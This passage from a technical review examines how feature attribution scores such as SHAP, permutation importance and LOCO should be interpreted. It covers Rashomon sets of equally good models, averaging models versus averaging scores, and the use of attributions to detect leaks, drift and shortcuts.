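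The association property also conflicts with one use that Haufe and colleagues want attribution to have, discovering complex interactions among genes. If two genes affected a disease the way the two coins determine their outcome, neither gene alone would be associated with the disease, so the property would require both to score zero. A suppressor's score is a false positive only if someone reads it as evidence that the feature alone is associated with the outcome.

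König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, show how to make the score easier to read. For squared error and the best possible model, they split a LOCO score into what the feature explains alone, what its interactions add, and what its dependence on the other features adds or removes. To find the interaction part, the analyst trains a second model that may only add a function of this feature to a function of all the others. Whatever the full model explains beyond this is due to interaction. Applied to three examples, the method gives:

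| Feature | Alone | Interaction | Dependence | LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, with blood pressure | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One of the two coins | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Income, with rent (correlation 0.8) | 1 | 0 | −0.64 | 0.36 |

Age and the coin both score zero alone, but age owes its LOCO score to dependence and the coin to interaction.

Martin and Haufe instead change the Shapley value itself. Their version computes what a feature adds when someone sets the other features by intervention rather than observing them. In the breakfast example, this gives carbohydrates a score of zero and credits their usefulness to the blood-sugar reading. The method requires knowing which variables cause which. It also divides the expected outcome rather than a particular model's prediction, so it can't show which inputs that model uses.

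### Which scores support which claims

Ewald and colleagues worked out what an analyst can infer from each performance-based score, including LOCI ("leave one covariate in"), which compares a model trained on a single feature with a constant prediction.

| Nonzero score | What it shows about the feature | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| LOCI | Associated with the outcome on its own | Best possible model |
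| PFI | Associated with the outcome on its own | Independent of the other features among cases with the same outcome |
| CFI | Associated once all the other features are known | None about the model, but the redrawn values must follow the right distribution |
| LOCO | Associated once all the other features are known | Best possible models with and without the feature |
| Conditional SAGE | Associated once some set of other features, possibly empty, is known | Best possible model |

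"Best possible" here means best under squared error or cross-entropy, a loss that evaluates predicted probabilities. A score of zero is weaker evidence, because it shows no association only if the model is the best possible under cross-entropy and, for PFI, the features are independent both overall and among cases with the same outcome. Scores estimated from data are rarely exactly zero, so the analyst also needs to test whether a score could be due to chance.

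Age, the suppressor, violates the assumption for PFI because age and blood pressure have a perfect positive correlation among patients with equally severe disease. Its PFI of 2 therefore doesn't show that age is associated with the disease on its own. The CFI of 1 correctly shows that they are associated once blood pressure is known.

PFI can be positive even when a feature has no conditional association with the outcome. In a counterexample from Ewald and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ are identical and unrelated to the outcome, and the model is again x₁ − x₂. Its prediction is always 0, yet shuffling x₁ raises the squared error by 2. CFI is 0 because x₁ is redrawn given x₂, which leaves its value unchanged. They also trained a linear model with interactions on simulated data. The model included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂ for two nearly identical features unrelated to the outcome, and both were relevant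 according to PFI.

Ewald and colleagues also apply the rules to 731 daily records of bicycle rentals, with 12 features. A random forest explained 90% of the variation in rentals on test data, but PFI and LOCO ranked the features differently. From the LOCO scores, they conclude that features including temperature and season carry information about rentals that the other features lack, a conclusion that a high PFI score doesn't support.

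Even the LOCO conclusion assumes that the forests with and without the feature are the best possible, and an R² of 0.90 doesn't show that they are. If the forest trained without temperature made poor use of the season and the date, temperature could get a positive score without adding any information. An analyst who only wants to know whether temperature is associated with rentals can test that directly, without a predictive model.

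### Bright pixels and high scores

In images, a high score may reflect how much a region stands out. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image classifier, on three versions of the data:

- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it helped to identify the animal.
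- In the balanced version, half of each had the watermark, so it carried no information about the animal.
- In the third version, no image had a watermark.

The networks trained on confounded images did use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similarly confounded images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on balanced images scored about 0.89 on both sets.

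Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods: integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation. They divided the average absolute score in the watermark's position by the average over the whole image. This ratio was typically about 1 for images without a watermark and 2 for the same images with one, whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced images. Across all the networks, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while the training data explained only 2% to 3%.

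They repeated the experiment with inverted colour codes, so that dark pixels rather than bright ones had high values. The pictures and the networks' accuracy were essentially unchanged, but with Gradient SHAP and one variant of relevance propagation, the watermark now lowered the ratio. In another experiment with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, brightening an image raised the share of importance given to its lightness under every method except Deconvolution, again largely regardless of training.

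The results are strong evidence against treating a highlighted region as informative about the task, but weaker evidence that the scores don't depend on the model. Even networks trained without watermarks became less accurate when one appeared, with their AUC falling from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced images, so the watermark affected their predictions. Taking absolute values also discarded the signs of the scores, which might have distinguished a network that had learned to associate watermarks with dogs.

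For some methods, the reversal under inverted colours probably happens because scores grow with a pixel's distance from a baseline. Integrated gradients, for example, commonly uses a baseline of zero, so pixels with high values get larger scores even if the network is equally sensitive to all pixels. Clark and colleagues used default settings and one type of network, and they didn't control the information in the animals themselves. Their percentages therefore don't apply to tables of borrowers, which have nothing like bright patches or edges.

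### Explanations reported as findings

Researchers often use attribution scores to draw conclusions about the world. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined more than 700 business papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited SHAP or LIME. Of these, 150 used one of the methods to explain a model, and 42% of those drew conclusions about the data from the results. Typical claims were that a feature had a positive impact on the outcome or mattered more than another.

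Ragodos and colleagues tested whether SHAP and LIME scores reflect each feature's true effect on the outcome. They simulated outcomes from linear equations, so they knew the true effects, and checked whether the scores had the right signs, ranked the features correctly and picked out the top features. The scores typically failed these checks, even when the features were independent and the model was accurate, and they did worse as the number of features grew.

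Part of the failure comes from reading a SHAP value as a slope. Even in a linear model, the value also depends on how far the feature is from its mean. For example, if higher income always raises the amount a lender recovers, income still has a negative SHAP value for every borrower with below-average income. Dividing the SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean gives the coefficient. Ragodos and colleagues found that this improved the match, as did averaging explanations over several accurate models. Neither method removed the problem, and the researchers recommend using the scores only to suggest hypotheses for separate tests.

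In a similar example from medical research, *SHAP-interpretable machine learning integrating exposures and multi-omics reveals immune alterations and biomarkers* uses SHAP values from a random forest to evaluate the "driving effects" of pollution, smoking and other exposures on regional patterns of lung disease. *Hidden low wellbeing among high-achieving students* is more careful and notes that its SHAP values describe contributions to predictions, not causal effects.

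### Why a score is not a causal effect

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers who decide whether to renew a subscription. They trained a boosted-tree model on eight features and compared its SHAP values with the true causal effects.

| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal | Reason |
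|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None | Customers who need the product use it more and report more bugs |
| Discount | Larger discounts, fewer renewals | Slightly positive | Customers with less need for the product get larger discounts |
| Advertising | More spending, more renewals | None | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do raise renewals |
| State of the economy | Better economy, more renewals | Positive | It is independent of the other causes |

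Bug reports improve the model's predictions because they contain information about a customer's need for the product, which the data don't record. But a company that introduced more bugs would lose customers. Performance-based scores would have the same problem, since removing bug reports would remove that information and raise the loss.

Advertising is easier to correct because the data include usage and upgrades, the two features that influence it. Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning, which works in three steps:

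1. Predict advertising from the features that may influence both advertising and renewal.
2. Predict renewal from the same features.
3. Test whether the unpredicted part of advertising is related to the unpredicted part of renewal.

After this adjustment, there was no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). The same adjustment would not work for discounts, because it can't account for an unmeasured need.

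Sarpong and Commey note that attributions are causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state and data rarely satisfy. Dillon and colleagues say the essential condition is that the feature is independent of the other features and of any unmeasured causes of the outcome. Assigning discounts at random would remove their link with customers' need. Even then, if discounts raised renewals partly by increasing usage, and the model included usage, that part of the effect could show up in the score for usage instead of the score for discounts.

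## Would an equally accurate model give the same ranking?

Two equally accurate models can rank the same features in opposite orders. Suppose the lender records each borrower's income twice, once from payslips and once from bank statements. Both records have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The amount recovered from a defaulted loan equals the average of the two records plus noise with variance 1. Three analysts each build a model to predict this amount. The first model outputs the payslip income, the second outputs the bank income, and the third outputs the average of the two.

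| Model | Squared error | PFI, payslip income | PFI, bank income | PFI, both shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip income | 1.005 | 1.99 | 0 | 1.99 |
| Bank income | 1.005 | 0 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Average of the two | 1.000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.99 |

The first two models make almost the same predictions, but their scores are opposite, and their marginal SHAP values would be too. Neither analyst has made a mistake, and more data would not settle which record matters more.

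Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. A Rashomon set contains every model of a given class whose loss is at most a chosen amount above that of a reference model, usually the best one found. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026), which collects such sets for regressions with few features, reports a similar pair. Feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600, with about the same importance.

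### The range of importance over good models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure a model's reliance on a feature by dividing the two losses in PFI instead of subtracting them, so 1 means no reliance. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set:

MCR = [min MR(f), max MR(f)], over all f in the class with loss(f) ≤ loss(reference) + ε

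If the lower end of the range is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the feature. If the upper end is close to 1, no good model relies on it much, and the analyst can drop it.

In the income example, linear models with a loss within 5% of the best have a reliance on payslip income of about 1 to 9. The upper end comes from the model 2.08 × payslip income − 1.08 × bank income, whose two large terms nearly cancel. A limit on the size of the coefficients would exclude this model, so the range depends on the class of models as well as the tolerance ε.

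Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The COMPAS formula is secret, but a public dataset records its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. The researchers used kernel regression, a flexible method, to predict the violent-recidivism scores of 3,373 defendants, with a tolerance of 10%.

| Features shuffled together | Reliance of the reference model | Model class reliance | 95% confidence interval |
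|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Shuffling race and sex raises the loss of any good model in this class by at most 56%, while shuffling the other three features raises it by at least 77%. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest one in the COMPAS score. This conclusion requires some good model in the class to rely on each group of features as much as COMPAS does, which outsiders can't check. Prior offences can also act as a proxy for race where arrest rates differ between groups, and the analysis counts any such effect under prior offences, so the low figure for race and sex doesn't show that the scores are unrelated to race.

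Looking at only one class of models can also give a misleading range of importance scores. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) searched across boosted trees, neural networks, single trees and other classes for models within 5% of the best, using a version of the COMPAS data with only yes-or-no features. It scaled each model's PFI scores so that its top feature scored 1. Among small decision trees alone, the importance of one feature derived from the number of prior offences ran from 0 to 1, with most trees near one end or the other. In the mixed set, its importance was between 0.25 and 0.6 for most models.

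### From a range to a distribution

A range doesn't show whether its extremes are typical, so later methods summarise the whole set of models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the feature ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 near-optimal ones. For a bank dataset, the rank correlation was −0.22, so the best tree was a worse guide than a random ranking would be on average. Using the best 100 trees raised the correlation to 0.64. For a diabetes dataset, the correlation was 0.71 for the best tree and 0.89 for the best 100.

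The Rashomon set also changes with the data. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap samples (random samples with replacement) from a simulated dataset of 124 cases. Across these samples, the number of near-optimal trees ranged from ten to over ten thousand. The importance of one feature ran from −0.1 to 0.33 in one sample, so some good models did not rely on it, but from 0.33 to 0.36 in another, where every good model relied on it.

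Their remedy is to find the Rashomon set for each bootstrap sample, compute the feature's importance in every model, and average the resulting distributions. For a feature j and any value k,

RIDⱼ(k) = average over bootstrap samples of the share of good models in which j has importance of at most k

In four simulations, intervals from this distribution contained the true importance in new datasets 95% of the time, while each competing method almost always missed it for at least one feature. The intervals were also more stable. When Donnelly and colleagues repeated the analysis on independently generated noisy data, the median overlap between intervals was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.55 for methods that ignore sampling.

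They then looked for genes that predict a high level of HIV activity in infected cells. The gene LINC00486, which no one had linked to HIV, ranked first, with a 78.4% probability of having positive importance. Model class reliance would rarely have identified this gene, because its range included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples. All the cells came from two donors, so resampling them shows how the result might vary with other cells from the same two people, but not with other patients.

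An average over good models also needs a rule for weighting them. Donnelly and colleagues give each tree in a sample's set equal weight, so a pattern that many slightly different trees can express counts more than one that only a few can express.

### Five sources of variation

A score can change for five reasons: a different random shuffle, test set, training set, training seed (the algorithm's random starting point), or choice of model. Most confidence intervals account for only some of these.

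| Interval or spread | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over repeated shuffles | The shuffle | Test cases, fitted model |
| SAGE's usual intervals | The sampled orders of the features | Fitted model |
| Test on each case's loss | Test cases | Fitted model, or both models for LOCO |
| Corrected t-test over refits | Shuffle, test cases, training cases, and the seed unless the analyst fixes it | Learning algorithm |
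| Bootstrap interval for model class reliance | Test cases, choice of model within the class | The class, the reference model |
| Rashomon Importance Distribution | The sample, choice of model within the class | The class |

Burk and colleagues exclude SAGE's intervals from their software's inference methods because nobody knows how often those intervals contain the true value. For a fixed model, they offer the conditional predictive impact, which tests whether a CFI score is above zero across test cases. A similar test for LOCO compares the losses of the two models case by case.

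To account for variation in the training sample, the analyst must split the data and refit the model many times. The refits share most of their training cases, so their scores are not independent and an ordinary t-test would understate the uncertainty. The corrected test multiplies the variance of the scores by 1/J + (test cases / training cases) instead of 1/J, where J is the number of refits. With 25 refits and 90% of the data used for training, which is one recommended design, this nearly doubles the standard error. Even with the corrected test, if an analyst tests 20 irrelevant features at the 5% level, one will appear important on average, so Burk and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple tests.

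Intervals are of little help if the class of models is wrong. Fisher and colleagues fitted linear models to increasingly curved data and checked whether 95% intervals contained the reliance of the true function. Under moderate curvature, ordinary bootstrap intervals began to fail, while intervals for model class reliance remained reliable but were two to four times as wide. Under strong curvature both failed, and larger samples generally made coverage worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

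Changing only the random seed can change a network's feature attributions. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small neural networks on each of three tabular datasets, using the same data in the same order and varying only the initial weights. On breast-cancer data, all 100 came within 5% of the best accuracy, and their predicted probabilities were almost identical. On most of the datasets and measures, the networks' attributions still differed widely from one another.

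They first had to rule out approximation error. With 25 sampled coalitions, the default in the software they used, repeated KernelSHAP runs on the same breast-cancer network differed by tens of thousands on average. With 50 coalitions, the average difference was 0.45. The larger differences probably arose because 25 coalitions are too few to determine scores for 30 features. An analyst who saw only the 25-coalition runs might have attributed the differences to the model.

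### Averaging models or averaging scores

An analyst with ten equally good models can score the features in each model and average the scores, or average the models' predictions and score the features in the combined model. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, ICML 2026) shows that the second approach is better for LOCO and SAGE.

The reason lies in each model's excess risk, the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the best possible model. LOCO is a difference between two models' losses, so its error is

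estimated LOCO − true LOCO = excess risk without the feature − excess risk with it + sampling error

Suppose the best possible losses are 4 with the feature and 5 without it, so the true LOCO score is 1. If the fitted models have excess risks of 0.8 and 0.3, the estimate is 5.3 − 4.8 = 0.5. Ten such estimates also average about 0.5, because averaging scores leaves the excess risks as they were. Averaging predictions reduces them, because the models' individual errors partly cancel. For squared error, Paillard and colleagues find that the error of the LOCO score shrinks by the factor

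ρ + (1 − ρ) / B

where B is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their outputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55. The excess risks fall to 0.44 and 0.165, and the estimate rises to about 0.73. The exact factor assumes that averaging shrinks both excess risks equally, which fails if the models with and without the feature have different systematic errors. SAGE benefits for the same reason, since it also compares losses with different sets of features known.

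CFI uses the same model before and after redrawing the feature, so the excess risk appears on both sides and cancels. For squared error, the result is exact if the redrawn values follow the right distribution. The predictions then have the same average square before and after, which leaves

CFI = 2 × (E[Y f(X)] − E[Y f(X̃)])

where X̃ contains the redrawn value. This expression is linear in f, so the CFI of an average model equals the average of the separate CFI scores.

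Paillard and colleagues group PFI with CFI, under an assumption that rules out very strong dependence between features. The two income records show why this assumption matters. Averaging the PFI scores of the payslip and bank models gives each record a score of 0.995, but computing PFI on the averaged model gives each record 0.50.

They tested both approaches on three simulated datasets with 20 features and 512 cases, repeating each experiment 100 times. For LOCO, scoring the averaged neural network consistently brought the scores closer to their large-sample values and separated relevant from irrelevant features better. SAGE scores also improved. For PFI, averaging made the predictions much more accurate but barely changed the quality of the scores, and the differences for CFI were negligible.

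Ten boosted-tree models predicted body mass index from 50 blood proteins in 46,382 UK Biobank participants. Averaging the models' predictions explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for a typical single model. LOCO scores for this averaged model clearly picked out two proteins related to insulin, IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, whereas averaging the separate models' scores gave error bars that largely overlapped zero. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because the ten models had widely varying settings, some of them probably poor, and a careful analyst would tune each one. The breast-cancer test, with 572 patients and 50 genes, is stronger because the researchers knew which genes mattered. Ten were known drivers of the cancer's subtypes, and the researchers had shuffled the values of the other 40 across patients. For both neural networks and logistic regression, scoring the averaged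 model found the drivers sooner than averaging the separate models' scores.

### Measuring reliability

*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) compared popular global importance methods across many tabular datasets by repeatedly changing the split between training and test data. The importance rankings were often unstable, and less stable than the predictions. More accurate models didn't have more stable rankings, and no method was consistently the most stable.

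More data can make the choice of top features more consistent. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, measured how consistently methods picked the same top features across 100 bootstrap samples. Scores above 0.75 count as excellent. They measured the amount of data as the number of cases in the rarer class per feature.

| Model and data per feature | SAGE | Shapley effects | Mean absolute SHAP |
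|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 5 | 0.74 | 0.81 | – |
| Logistic regression, 18 | 0.82 | 0.85 | – |
| Boosted trees, 100 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Boosted trees, 200 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

The boosted trees had an AUC of 1.0 in both settings. With 100 cases per feature, the methods still almost never picked exactly the right set of features, even though stability was 0.73 or 0.74.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader metric, the Explanation Reliability Index. It equals 1 / (1 + drift), where drift is the average distance between an explanation and the explanations produced after a small change. Separate versions cover noise in the inputs, redundant features, retraining, shifts in the data and the passage of time. On brain recordings, motion-sensor data, electricity demand and images, the paper reports widespread failures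 by SHAP and integrated gradients. Measures of statistical dependence did better.

The index is higher when scores are stable, even where an accurate explanation should change. A method that gave every feature the same score for every model would have a perfect index of 1. If retraining moves a model from payslip income to bank income, correct SHAP values must change too, but the index treats this change as unreliability. The index also falls when a feature's score drops because the data contain a copy of it. For the model that averages the two income records, SHAP gives each record 0.5 when both equal 1, whereas a single merged record would get 1. This lowers SHAP's index even though the scores correctly show that the model uses both records.

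### The deployed model and the data

If equally accurate models rank features differently, that is weak evidence against an explanation of one deployed model. If the lender uses the payslip model, payslip income has a PFI of 1.99 and bank income has 0, regardless of the scores in other models. An auditor of that model needs enough shuffles and test cases, but not a Rashomon set. Scoring an average of ten models would describe a model that the lender doesn't use. Differences between models become a practical problem when the lender retrains, because an applicant could then get a different reason for the same decision.

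Claims about borrowers in general need much more evidence than one model's ranking. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) warns that researchers who each rely on one model can draw different conclusions from the same data. A ranking that changes with the seed can't show which feature matters more in the world. A stable ranking can still be wrong if every model in the class shares a fault or the data lack an important cause. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) tries to account for this problem in the analysis.

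A broader claim can hold across models even when their rankings differ. Shuffling both income records together raises the loss by 1.99 in all three of the lender's models. The data therefore support the claim that income helps to predict recoveries, but not that one income record matters more than the other.

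## Can attributions find faults in a trained model?

Attributions can point to the feature behind a fault, but an analyst usually needs other information to recognise the fault, such as recent outcomes or knowledge of how the data was produced. The table lists four common faults in a lender's model and the scores that should show them.

| Fault | Example | Where it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked information | A column that staff fill in only after a borrower defaults | Very high scores of both kinds, even on held-out data |
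| Shortcut | One branch happened to handle most of the bad loans, so the model penalises its code | A high contribution score, and a poor performance score on data where the pattern fails |
| Corrupted input | After a software update, annual incomes arrive as monthly ones | A sudden fall in the performance score of income |
| Drift | Long job tenure slowly stops predicting repayment | A gradual fall in the performance score of tenure |

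### Leaked information

Attributions often make leaks easy to see, because a model whose inputs reveal the label uses little else. *AquaSense-ICS* (2026) describes a dataset for monitoring water quality and detecting attacks on water systems. In the first version of its benchmark, the label was a function of columns that the classifier also received as inputs. Accuracy did not reveal the problem, but SHAP assigned 99.7% of the total importance to those columns and their augmented copies. The classifier had merely reconstructed the labelling rule. Held-out data would not expose such a leak, because their labels follow the same rule.

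If two columns contain the same leaked answer, LOCO and CFI give both columns scores near zero, so PFI or marginal SHAP is the better check.

*Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) checks for leaks before training any model. For each feature, it builds a lookup table that predicts the most common outcome among cases with the same value. It then compares L, the share of cases the table gets right, with p, the share that belongs to the most common outcome overall:

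L* = (L − p) / (1 − p)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 borrowers defaulted, and staff marked only 180 of the defaulters as "sent to collections". The table gives the right outcome for 980 borrowers, so L* is (0.98 − 0.8) / 0.2 = 0.9. A file number would score a perfect 1, because each value occurs once and the table records the outcome for each. This suits the paper's purpose of finding identifier-like columns, but someone looking for leaks should build the table on one part of the data and test it on another. The check also misses leaks that appear only when two columns are combined.

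None of these scores can distinguish a feature that leaks the target from a legitimate feature that predicts very well. Telling them apart requires knowing when and how each column gets its values.

### Dividing the loss instead of the prediction

Corrupted inputs and drift appear after training, so finding them requires tracking attribution scores over time. Lundberg and colleagues track SHAP values of the loss, which use the same Shapley formula but define the worth of a coalition as the model's loss on the case instead of its prediction.

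The table shows the squared error of the earlier model, f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab, for two possible outcomes when a = b = 1 and the baseline is (0,0).

| Features known | Prediction | Error if the outcome is 22 | Error if the outcome is 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 144 | 4 |
| a only | 14 | 64 | 4 |
| b only | 12 | 100 | 0 |
| Both | 22 | 0 | 100 |

The SHAP values of the prediction are 7 for a and 5 for b, whatever the outcome. If the outcome is 22, the SHAP values of the loss are −90 for a and −54 for b, so both features lowered the error. If the outcome is 12, they are +50 and +46, so both raised it. Averaging a feature's loss values over recent cases shows whether it still lowers the error, but only once the outcomes are known.

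### Three faults in hospital records

Lundberg and colleagues tried this on 147,000 procedures performed at two hospitals between June 2012 and May 2016. A boosted-tree model used 2,185 features, including diagnosis codes, locations and words from free-text notes, to predict how long each patient would spend in the operating room, which could help hospitals schedule surgery. They trained the model on the first year of data, simulated deployment by running it on the next three years, and plotted each feature's effect on the loss over time.

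The researchers planted one fault themselves. From a point about two thirds of the way into the records, they labelled operating room 6 as room 13 and room 13 as room 6. The swap didn't visibly change the model's overall error, because the two rooms handled only a small fraction of the procedures. But in the plot for room 6, the attribution values jumped from negative to positive at the swap.

The plots also revealed two previously unknown problems. Shortly after the simulated deployment began, the error due to the general-anaesthesia feature spiked. The researchers went back to the hospital and found that a link in the records system had temporarily broken. Staff completed the anaesthesia note as usual, but the system stopped filling in the type of anaesthesia.

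The other problem was drift. One feature marks patients having an ablation for atrial fibrillation, a procedure that treats an irregular heartbeat. The feature lowered the error during training and early deployment, then became less useful, and by the end was raising the error. By then, a catheter that freezes tissue instead of burning it, better sensors on the older type of catheter, and specialised technologists had shortened the procedure, but the model was still predicting the old durations.

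The two unplanned discoveries are the strongest evidence for the method, because the researchers traced each to a cause outside the data. The room swap is less convincing as a test of detection, since they knew which plot to check and when. A hospital would have 2,185 plots to watch, and some would jump by chance. But the atrial-fibrillation trend would still be significant after correcting for that many features, because its p-value was 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ and the corrected threshold would be about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

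A hospital also learns on the same day how long a procedure took, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults.

### Monitoring without outcomes

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022) proposes comparing the SHAP values of predictions on training data with those on new data, which doesn't require knowing the outcomes. In one simulation, the outcome was the product of two independent features plus a little noise. In the new data, each feature had the same distribution as before, but the two had a correlation of 0.2. With 50,000 cases in each dataset, tests on the separate features detected no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while tests on their SHAP values did (p below 10⁻¹⁴⁷).

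Monitoring the predictions would have shown the shift just as clearly, because when a model multiplies two features that average zero, each feature's marginal SHAP value is half the prediction. The alarm also didn't mean that the model's formula had become wrong, since the outcome was still the product of the features. A better argument for monitoring marginal SHAP values is that they aren't affected when a feature the model doesn't use changes its distribution, whereas a test on the inputs would raise an alarm.

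The method can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome if the distribution of the inputs stays the same, because a fixed model's SHAP values don't depend on the outcomes. Mougan and colleagues give an example of such a change in which the SHAP values differ, but only because they trained a second model on the new outcomes.

The entries below apply this to the hospital faults. They follow from the definitions, assuming the two rooms were equally busy with similar procedures and the mix of patients stayed the same.

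| Fault | Statistics of the inputs | SHAP values of the predictions | SHAP values of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped rooms | No change | Little or no change | Change |
| Blank anaesthesia field | Change | Change | Change |
| Shorter heart procedures | No change | No change | Change |

Later work mostly combines attribution with other checks. *FMMO* (2026), a framework for monitoring models whose outcomes arrive late or never, supplements attribution with accuracy estimates based on the model's confidence and tests for drift in several features at once. It describes each component as inadequate alone. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses changes in SHAP values to find the causes of drift in supply-chain forecasts and to choose a repair.

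*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) uses the same comparison to look for unequal treatment. A second classifier predicts a person's social group from the SHAP values of the model's prediction for that person. If it does better than chance, features contribute differently to the model's predictions for different groups.

### Shortcuts that the analyst suspects

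Held-out data from the same source as the training data contain the same shortcut, so the shortcut looks like a good feature when it is scored by performance on those data. Researchers have therefore mostly looked for shortcuts with contribution scores. In a famous case from 2019, which Clark and colleagues recount, Lapuschkin and colleagues saw high attributions on a photographer's watermark in an image classifier that distinguished horses from cars. They then found that the watermark occurred mainly with one class. Clark and colleagues dispute the conclusion many readers drew, that attribution can reliably reveal shortcuts. In their own experiments, watermarks also scored high in networks for which the watermarks carried no information.

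A fairer test is to plant a fault and see whether the scores reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs using images that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. Most of the 15 attribution methods correctly put much of their weight on the background.

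Other faults were harder to detect from attributions. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, a mislabelled image got nearly the same attributions from the resulting network as from one trained with the right label. The two sets of attributions scored between 0.73 and 0.99 for visual similarity, where 1 means identical. Some methods' attributions also changed little after the researchers randomized the weights in the network's upper layers.

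The same group planted shortcuts in medical images for a later study. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. For X-rays of children's hands, used to estimate bone age, the tag gave these similarity scores:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
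|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's attributions for tagged images, against the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model's attributions for tagged images, against the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty against sound model, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The faulty model's attributions concentrated on the tag, but the sound model's attributions did so nearly as much, although it hardly used the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, even for an analyst who suspects one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

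More recent tests vary the strength of the planted shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) presents a method that traces a prediction back to regions of the training images. It tests the method by pasting a patch into a growing share of one class of training images, then applying the method to pictures of ships with the same patch. As the patch became more common in training, a growing share of the most important pixels fell inside it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a coloured block in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of ten points, and checks whether the scores of real visual concepts follow the model's shift towards the block. Such tests are more demanding than those using a single faulty model, because a method that always highlights the patch would fail them, but the researcher still knows in advance where to look.

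### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An analyst who doesn't know about the tag may never look at a tagged image. The last row of the table therefore compares the two models' attributions on untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions don't reveal an unknown shortcut. The result for guided backpropagation supports this, since the two models' attributions looked much alike. For the other three methods, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the attributions did differ. But an analyst rarely has a sound model for comparison, and the attributions of two sound networks can also differ if the networks were trained from different random seeds.

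*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) tries to make the search systematic by dividing images into blocks, ranking the blocks by importance over a whole dataset, and using permutation tests to compare the rankings of three models. Nobody has to name the shortcut or mark its location beforehand, but the method still needs suitable models to compare.

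In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 participants to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those who hadn't been warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating of the faulty model was 3 with SmoothGrad attributions and 4 with no explanation. The attributions made these participants more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model. Warning participants about possible shortcuts changed neither median. In the 2020 study, 54 participants did reject a model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they saw its wrong predictions.

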